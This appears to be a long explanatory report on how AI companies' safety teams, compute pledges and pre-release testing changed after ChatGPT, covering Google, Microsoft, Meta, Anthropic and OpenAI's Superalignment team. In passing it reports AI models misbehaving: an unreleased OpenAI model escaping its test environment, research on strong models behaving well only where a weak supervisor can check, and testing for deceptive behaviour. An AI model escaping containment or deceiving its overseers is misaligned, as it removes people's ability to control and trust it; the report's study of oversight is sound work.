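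Neither note mentions ChatGPT. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind. In February, Alphabet had announced that it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", investments with less immediate impact, because other parts of the business were starting to use its technology. Hassabis said the leaders had been coordinating their work "over recent months". These details are consistent with a response to ChatGPT, but Google could have had reason to combine two expensive teams doing similar research anyway. The evidence that ChatGPT prompted the merger is mostly timing and journalists' interpretation, so it is weaker than the evidence for the code red.

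### DeepMind's rules on publishing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. It cited seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and scientists said the lab refused to release others at all. One scientist told the newspaper that being unable to publish was "a career killer", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

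The most worrying claims for safety are about papers that exposed faults. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models or weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily adds that managers feared looking "hostile" to a competitor. Delaying such a paper can be justified, since publishing a security flaw before the other company has fixed it may help attackers, but delaying it to avoid offence does not help people who use the faulty product.

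DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. It acknowledged changing the policy, so the dispute is over how far the change went and why DeepMind made it. Many of the restricted papers were probably about commercially valuable techniques, and people who worry about a race to build stronger AI might be glad to see fewer of those published. The rules also make it harder to judge how much safety research a lab does by counting its published papers, because it may be doing research that it doesn't release.

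ChatGPT contributed to this indirectly. ITdaily traces the change to the 2023 merger and says that teams working on commercial Gemini products get more resources than research teams. The Next Web also mentions competition from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Dean's February 2023 order is much better evidence that ChatGPT made Google more secretive, since it came within three months of ChatGPT's launch.

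Some DeepMind staff felt that the lab's purpose had changed. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer there who said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Nolan also reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks AI workers. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026, when Hassabis stepped back from running the lab, it hired only about two. Competitors' pay and shares also drew people away, and the figures don't separate safety researchers from everyone else.

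### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and main investor, so it gained from ChatGPT's success instead of having to catch up with it. It also began changing its safety staff before ChatGPT came out.

In the spring of 2022, ethicists and other Microsoft employees warned in several documents about the technology behind a planned chatbot. Microsoft was therefore working towards a chatbot at least six months before ChatGPT's release. The *New York Times* article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* compared the employees' concerns with those of the Google reviewers who later tried to stop Bard.

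Microsoft's ethics and society team, one of the groups that dealt with such risks, helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. A former member said that designers would read the principles and not know how they applied, so the team created rules for them. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, and that a reorganisation in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, left it with about seven.

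Platformer obtained audio of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the cut. He described "very very high" pressure from chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider because of the team's concerns about harm to society. Montgomery refused, saying that "unfortunately the pressures remain the same". He said the team was "evolving", with more of the work moving into individual product teams.

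This recording is some of the strongest evidence in any of these cases that pressure to ship products shrank a safety team. It is also strong evidence that ChatGPT didn't cause most of the reduction, because it did not exist yet. Montgomery was talking about the promise of OpenAI's models, which Microsoft was already putting into its own products.

Microsoft released an AI version of its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot gave inaccurate and sometimes unhinged answers, and Microsoft put new limits on it that month, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage in Pixel Envy's *Google’s Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. In March, Microsoft said Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new since the relaunch. The company had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion in annual revenue.

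On 6 March Montgomery told the remaining members of the ethics and society team that Microsoft was closing it. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people across the company at the time. Fortune (2023) wrote that the closure was easy to interpret as the removal of "bothersome friction" in a competitive market. That may be true, but cost cutting explains the loss of seven jobs at least as well, and no recording from March links the closure to ChatGPT.

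Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased its responsible AI staff, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company. Platformer counted three groups still working on AI risks at Microsoft after the closure. Putting ethics staff inside product teams is sensible because they can raise problems while a design is still easy to change, though they may also answer to the managers who want to launch it. Microsoft gave no yearly numbers, so its statement doesn't show whether this staff grew or shrank during the months in question.

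Also in October 2022, there was a dispute over Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. The team warned that the tool could closely imitate living artists and proposed blocking artists' names from prompts. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns.

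### Meta's approvals and its Responsible AI team

Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, but it attracted little interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that it was boring "because it was made safe". For example, it changed the subject if a user brought up religion. LeCun's explanation is a little too simple, because BlenderBot also made racist comments. Meta withdrew another AI tool, Galactica, in November 2022 after three days of criticism over its inaccurate and sometimes biased summaries of scientific research.

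After ChatGPT's release, Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to speed up its AI approvals, one employee told *The Washington Post* in an article carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Before launching a product or publishing research, staff had to answer questions about the risks of publicising it, including how people might misinterpret it. Public relations staff also reviewed some projects. Some of the delay therefore protected Meta's reputation more than its users. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's AI research lab, replied that the company wanted efficient reviews but that "the priority is to make the right decisions". The memos don't establish that Meta approved anything faster.

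Meta reorganised around generative AI. In February 2023 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a new group to build models for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The group reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, according to *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?*. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, whose job was to prevent harm from the company's AI. Verdict reported that most of the team's members went to the generative AI group and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta had laid off some of the team earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

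Meta's spokesman, Jon Carvill, said in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* that the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the team's former members would keep supporting this work across Meta. That may be accurate, since people who move to a product group can still work on safety. But Meta lost a separate team whose main job was safety, and Verdict described the move as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI.

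Meta moved its AI teams closer to its products in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Meta (2022) said it wanted to use AI to create "new features and products for billions of people". Other companies had made similar changes, including Microsoft, which integrated its AI research more closely with its cloud business in 2018, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. In September 2022 Meta closed a separate group, the Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists, and planned to reassign most of them, according to Fortune (2022). Meta was also short of money for staff, having cut 13% of its workforce in 2022 and planned more layoffs in 2023.

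Meta probably wanted a generative AI product group in early 2023 because of ChatGPT, and that group then took in most of the Responsible AI team. ChatGPT does not explain why Meta had been breaking up central ethics teams since 2022, and there is no public memo or recording of Meta's reason for breaking up the Responsible AI team.

### Anthropic starts selling Claude

In March 2023 Anthropic began selling access to Claude, the chatbot it had held back the year before. Its stated reason was that other public systems had nearly caught up. If Anthropic had waited to avoid starting a race, keeping Claude private would achieve much less now that ChatGPT had started one.

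Still, this is Anthropic's own account of a commercial decision, and the company had another reason to sell a product. Its plan for safety research depended on large models, which are expensive to train, so it would eventually need revenue whatever OpenAI did. ChatGPT may have mainly affected when Anthropic entered the market.

Selling Claude also put Anthropic under the pressures its founders had objected to at OpenAI, including the need to satisfy customers and keep up with competitors. Anthropic has no known equivalent from 2023 of Google's reassigned trust and safety staff or Microsoft's recorded meeting. This may be because its safety work was better protected. It may also be because the company was small, with fewer people who could leak information and no large ethics department to close.

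### How the four cases compare

The evidence that ChatGPT caused a change is strongest for Google. It includes a memo, a recording and an internal presentation, all dating from within about two months of the launch. The changes affected staff, review times and acceptable risk. Google also reversed its public position in under five months, between Ghahramani's refusal and the release of Bard.

According to the best document, Microsoft made its main cut before ChatGPT, because of pressure to sell OpenAI's models. At Meta, the link between ChatGPT and pressure for faster approvals comes from one unnamed employee's account of the memos, and layoffs and an earlier reorganisation help explain what happened to the ethics staff. Anthropic's written reason for changing its release policy closely fits ChatGPT as the cause, but there is no evidence that the change took people away from safety research.

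Companies also used one another's behaviour to decide how careful to be. Anthropic said so openly when it compared Claude with what was already public. Google's executives noted that smaller organisations worried less about releasing chatbots. One company's release can therefore weaken everyone else's reasons for waiting.

Gebru thought Google had been slow mainly because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. After ChatGPT, she said, Google might see "a threat to their core business, so maybe they should take a risk".

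## The 20% compute promise to OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

On 5 July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, and one of its two leaders resigned, saying the team had struggled to get computing power. Because OpenAI had promised a specific share, this complaint is easier to measure than most complaints that products crowd out safety work.

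### What OpenAI promised

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They explained in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) why they expected RLHF to fail on systems much smarter than people, who couldn't reliably judge the answers. Their plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". Before relying on it, they would have to:

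- train it on tasks too hard for people to mark, using other AI systems to help with the marking;
- search its behaviour and its internal workings for problems;
- deliberately train some badly behaved models and check that their tests caught them.

The team gave itself four years. Its plan would need many chips for experiments and far more once the automated researcher existed. The work was separate from product work, and OpenAI said it was in addition to efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer. Leike posted that most of the old alignment team had joined and that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

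OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Almost every part of that phrase matters:

- "Secured" could mean chips OpenAI was already using, or it could include chips it had ordered or contracted to rent later. OpenAI didn't specify.
- "To date" fixes the amount at what OpenAI had in July 2023. Chips it secured afterwards don't count.
- "Over the next four years" gives a deadline of July 2027 but no schedule.

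OpenAI also promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", not for the Superalignment team alone. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

Press coverage tended to make the promise sound bigger. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". A reader could easily take this to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have until 2027, a much larger amount.

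### How much compute the team received

OpenAI divided its chips among research teams in a budget it reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, which was GPU time beyond their team's allocation. A team with a small budget could still run large experiments if managers approved its flex requests.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said its total compute never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to Kahn, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's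 requests for comment.

One of these people said OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Without an agreed schedule, the team couldn't show that it was owed more in any particular quarter.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more precise figure in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, in passages that Zvi quotes. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If so, the percentage may overstate the team's share of OpenAI's computing power, because an old chip does less work in an hour than a new one. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware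 for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

Other outlets lost some of the detail when they repeated the story. Tech Brew reported that the team's 1% to 2% was "on the oldest hardware", but the researcher had said only that most of it was.

Leike complained publicly about compute. The other sources spoke anonymously, and some may have talked to both publications. They had a reason to stay anonymous. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this provision and was changing its paperwork, and that he hadn't known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed". The sources agree on the main point, and nobody at OpenAI has publicly given a higher figure for the team, so the team very likely got far less than it expected, even if 1% to 2% is only a rough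 estimate.

### Why 1% can be consistent with a 20% promise

A pledge based on past compute becomes a smaller share of a company's total as the company grows. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and its yearly compute over the next four years was 100, 200, 400 and 800 units. The table compares two readings of the pledge with a steady 1% to 2% share.

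| Year | OpenAI's compute | Pledge as 20 units in total | Pledge as 20 units every year | 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 200 | 5 | 20 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 400 | 5 | 20 | 4 to 8 |
| 4 | 800 | 5 | 20 | 8 to 16 |
| Total | 1,500 | 20 (1.3%) | 80 (5.3%) | 15 to 30 |

On the narrower reading, OpenAI could keep its promise in full while spending only 1.3% of its compute on the problem. A team that got 1% to 2% every year for four years could end up with more than the 20 units. *The New Yorker*'s figure therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the 1% and the 20% are shares of different totals.

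But growth can't excuse a shortfall against the pledge itself, because the 20 units stay fixed as the company grows and so become easier to spare. They are a fifth of OpenAI's compute in the first year and one-fortieth in the fourth.

The team also lasted only about ten and a half months. If OpenAI had spread the 20 units evenly, the team would have received a little over 4 units by mid-May 2024. A share of 1% to 2% would have given it less than 2 units. Even if OpenAI's compute had been twice as large that year, 2% would have been only about 3.5 units. If the promise meant 20 units every year, the team should have received about 17.

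The reports fit only a schedule that left nearly all the compute to the fourth year, and OpenAI closed the team before its first year was over. OpenAI could still meet the narrower pledge through other alignment work by July 2027, but outsiders would know only if it published figures. Leike's experience suggests that OpenAI's leaders were not planning to meet the pledge. According to Farrow and Marantz, when he complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

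### What the team produced

The team's best-known work is an experiment that OpenAI published in December 2023. It addressed the problem that led to the team's creation, which was how a person can train a system that is better than they are at the task. Since no superhuman system was available, Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used a small AI model in place of the person and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They called the effect they were looking for "weak-to-strong generalisation".

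1. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to do a task using correct answers.
2. The small model then labelled new examples and made many mistakes.
3. They trained a much stronger model, GPT-4, on those faulty labels.
4. They compared the result with a version of GPT-4 trained on correct answers, which showed the best performance they could hope for.

Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

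(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

For example, suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, and the strong model gets 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model has then recovered half the gap. A score of zero would mean it did no better than the weak model.

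The strong models consistently did better than their teachers. They had already learned a lot about the tasks in their original training, and the faulty labels were often enough to bring that knowledge out. Burns and colleagues then changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained this way with a GPT-2-level teacher performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. The method worked much less well for training the reward models used in RLHF.

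The experiment showed that a strong model could learn the intended task from a weaker model that taught it poorly, but not that the weaker model could stop a strong model that was working against it. Kahn's description of the experiment as getting a weaker model "to control a more powerful one" is therefore too generous. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models might be very good at imitating human mistakes, in which case they would copy their teachers' errors instead of learning the intended task.

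Yang and colleagues (2024) later took up the question of control in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They gave strong models conflicting goals and found that some behaved well on cases the weak model understood but badly on others. The problem tended to grow as the gap in ability between the two models widened. This is a serious difficulty for the approach, since people would be relying on it when the gap was large.

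The experiment shows that the team could do useful research with the compute it had. A source told Kahn that a shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but Kahn doesn't describe them, so it is hard to say what the team would have produced with more.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The team lost its most powerful supporter in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. Sutskever voted to remove him, along with three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. According to Fortune (2024), they acted against the wishes of the chairman, Greg Brockman, who resigned immediately. The board chose Sutskever to tell Altman.

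OpenAI's employees rebelled, and within days Sutskever said he "deeply" regretted his role in ousting Altman and threatened to leave unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He later testified that he had supported Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman got his job back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

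In their sworn accounts from the 2026 Musk trial, the directors mostly described concerns about Altman's conduct rather than a fight between safety and product camps. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley listed similar concerns and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

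Sutskever had compiled a 52-page document about Altman. He told the court that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he and Farrow spoke to more than a hundred people and found no single decisive event.

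Safety still mattered to the directors. McCauley testified about growing doubts that the nonprofit board had real oversight of OpenAI's business as the stakes for AI safety were rising. A chief executive who misleads the board can also mislead it about safety, and some directors thought Altman had done so over GPT-4. But these accounts contain no claim that the board removed Altman over Superalignment's compute, and they give little reason to treat the crisis as a result of ChatGPT's success.

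### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever did not return to work after Altman came back. He announced his departure on 14 May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). In his farewell post, he did not complain about compute and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". According to Calcalist, he said in a 2025 deposition that he left because he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better. His departure is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI treated safety research.

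Leike was much more critical. On 17 May he posted that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

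Leike's complaint is the best single piece of testimony about the team. He ran the team and made the complaint immediately, under his own name. But he was also an unhappy employee who was leaving, and he didn't say how much compute the team had received or where the rest had gone.

OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other research groups. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing", and said practical experience could guide the work. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe.

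Their approach has some merit, since researchers can learn a great deal from real models, and a theory about superintelligence may turn out to be wrong once one exists. But OpenAI had set up Superalignment because it thought testing and human feedback would stop working once models became much smarter than the people checking them. The reply, at least as Kahn quotes it, did not explain why OpenAI was now less worried about this and did not mention the 20%.

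There was also a case for ending the separate team. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of research may have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". A safety researcher who sits with the people training the next model can see the model earlier and may find it easier to use their chips. The same article gave reasons to doubt that OpenAI's safety researchers would get these benefits. The new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman, and OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee consisted of Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board it was supposed to advise.

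In 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended the outcome. He said the alignment team, which he works on, still exists and is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". He described its work as looking for deceptive behaviour, getting models to confess to bad behaviour, and supervising the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He thought this work was as much about existential safety as the original team's. Zvi, who quoted him, accepted that the work was worth doing but thought most of it would help with current models and their near successors, not superintelligence.

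If roon is right, alignment research may have gained compute by losing its separate team. He gave no figures, though, and he was describing OpenAI two years later, after it had merged other safety teams into research too. His account also predates August 2026, when OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The compute overhead of about 20% that Constantin (2026) reports for OpenAI's new monitoring, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, is unrelated to the 2023 pledge.

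### Why the compute fell short

The obvious explanation is that OpenAI had too few chips and gave priority to its customers. It had already taken chips from research to keep ChatGPT running in early 2023, and its user numbers kept growing. Leike blamed products in general, and other researchers on the team thought profitable work was getting the best hardware.

The main problem with this explanation is that ChatGPT's success was no longer a surprise by July 2023. OpenAI's leaders had been dealing with it for seven months when they made the promise. They may have underestimated how much more compute they would need, but they knew that chips were short. The published accounts also don't show what OpenAI did instead with the chips that Superalignment requested. It may have used some to serve ChatGPT users and others to train new models or support other research teams.

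The failed removal of Altman probably made it even harder for the team to get compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the difficulty increased afterwards, and Leike's phrase "the past few months" fits that timing. The sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its compute, and that after Thanksgiving he had no access to its work and no role in directing it. They denied some news reports that he was still leading it remotely.

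One source disagreed with the others and said the shortage had existed from the start. The accounts are partly compatible, because a shortage that began in July could have worsened in November. But if this source is right, the boardroom crisis can't be the original cause. Murati's reported remark that the pledge was never realistic also suggests that the problem began before the crisis.

The promise's origins may also help explain the shortfall. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman had talked about endowing a prize for this kind of research, then in the spring of 2023 began to argue for a team inside OpenAI. Leike told them that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". It could help retain staff as soon as OpenAI announced it, whether or not anyone had worked out which chips the team would use. A serious plan to hand over compute worth perhaps more than a billion dollars would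 normally include a way to measure it, though Altman and the others may well have meant the pledge when they made it.

Most likely, OpenAI made a vague promise when chips were already scarce, and the team then lost the one person who could hold the company to it. Product demand probably caused a large part of the scarcity. The evidence that this demand directly deprived the team of compute is the opinion of people who worked there, which deserves weight but is not a record of where the chips went. OpenAI's quarterly budgets for 2023 and 2024 would settle much of this.

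### What the Musk trial added

Many of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, so the case might have produced such a record. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that during her years there the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether AI development needed huge amounts of compute. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice.

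Campbell worked on a different safety team, and her sworn evidence supports Leike's general complaint, but it doesn't include how much compute Superalignment had. According to the newspaper, she also said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment. That is hard to reconcile with Goldman and Kahn, who had reported the team's closure in May of that year.

Murati would have been a particularly useful witness on the pledge, since she helped decide on the team's requests and had reportedly called the commitment unrealistic. But the testimony that Khaleej Times reported was about Altman's honesty. The judge had limited what the lawyers could explore, telling them before the jury came in, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). She also stopped Musk's lawyer from bringing up the *New Yorker* article,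 Tech Brew reported.

The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't decide whether the company kept its promise to the Superalignment team.

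## Shorter safety testing before launches, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Later that week, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Jan Leike's resignation by calling for "rigorous testing". Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed its tests of the model for catastrophic risks into seven days.

Lost testing time is harder to judge than lost computing power. A team may finish its tests in a week because its software has improved, because the new model is much like the last one, or because its managers told it to hurry.

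### What testing before a release involves

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it can do dangerous things, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Outside experts attack the model to see how it fails. Engineers check the safeguards, including the model's refusals and the filters around it, and the developer publishes the results in a system card.

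OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from late 2023 and was revised in 2025, contains the company's rules for catastrophic risks. Under the 2025 version, staff run automated tests on every model the rules cover. Each test has a preset score that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can accept them, recommend safeguards or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

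More computers can speed up automated tests but help much less with the rest of the work. When a model fails a test, a tester has to work out whether the model or the test was at fault and, if it was the test, fix it and run it again. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers with three weeks or less can find obvious flaws but usually can't design new tests, build the tools a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat tests that went wrong.

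Skipping that work tends to make a model look safer than it is. A model may fail a hacking task because the task is too hard, or because nobody has yet given it the right tools and instructions, and testers can only find out which by trying more times. OpenAI accepts this in the framework and treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

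GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use the framework, according to the *Post*'s article, carried by the Sun Journal. Three people told the newspaper anonymously that safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three said the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

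A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week and said that the timing was "squeezed". He thought a week was enough, so the two sides disagree only about whether the tests were adequate.

His account is also the best defence of the launch. In the weeks before, the team held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he agreed a fallback plan with Mira Murati and other leaders. If testing revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. This was a sensible way to keep the date without releasing a model that had failed, but it protected users only from dangers that could be found in a week. The team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse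 the results. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" the representative recalled. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

Other testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers attacked various versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, which gave them about ten weeks before the public launch and about six weeks after it. The single week applied to the catastrophic-risk tests, which the team had planned to start "the moment we have the model". Because the launch date was fixed, any delay in finishing the model shortened the time for testing it.

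The *Post*'s sources did not explain why OpenAI's leaders wanted that date. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition is a plausible reason. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said under his own name that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so if he is right, the problem predated that launch.

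### The *Financial Times* report and the time outsiders had

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the change "reckless" and said this was the time to be more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. That article compared the few days for the o3 model with six months for GPT-4.

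Comparing GPT-4's six months with o3's few days probably exaggerates how much testing time fell. The six months covered all of OpenAI's work to make GPT-4 safer, including further training, while the few days covered only some testers' access to o3. OpenAI has not said how long outside testers had access to GPT-4.

Later models are easier to compare because *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long testers had access to each model before release. The figures come from system cards and testers' reports. Claude did the research and miclchen spot-checked it. Many developers never disclose these times, so the models listed may not be typical. The tester in most of these cases was METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own.

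| Model | Release | Tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | a week or less |
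| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time to test OpenAI's main models rose over this period from six days to three weeks. After six days with o1-preview, METR reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's abilities. It still described its o3 testing as done "in a relatively short time", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A note added to a copy of that article, All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, clarifies that METR did not mean it had less time than for o1. The *Financial Times*' sources may still be right that OpenAI's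 own staff or other outside groups had less time to test.

METR was more satisfied with the GPT-5 evaluation than with earlier ones. Its *Progress Report* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward", partly because OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

Anthropic sometimes gave outside testers even less time. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Anthropic had no product on ChatGPT's scale, so ChatGPT's success can't fully explain why labs gave testers so little time.

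Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Of the models in the table, GPT-5 came closest to this standard. METR first received it four weeks (20 business days) before release and spent about three weeks testing it.

### Missing and late system cards

A developer can also test a model and release it before publishing the results. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card, which reports the model's safety tests, on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch.

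OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, published the day after the release, is consistent with this. It covers every frontier model, but smaller updates only if their abilities have increased unexpectedly. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

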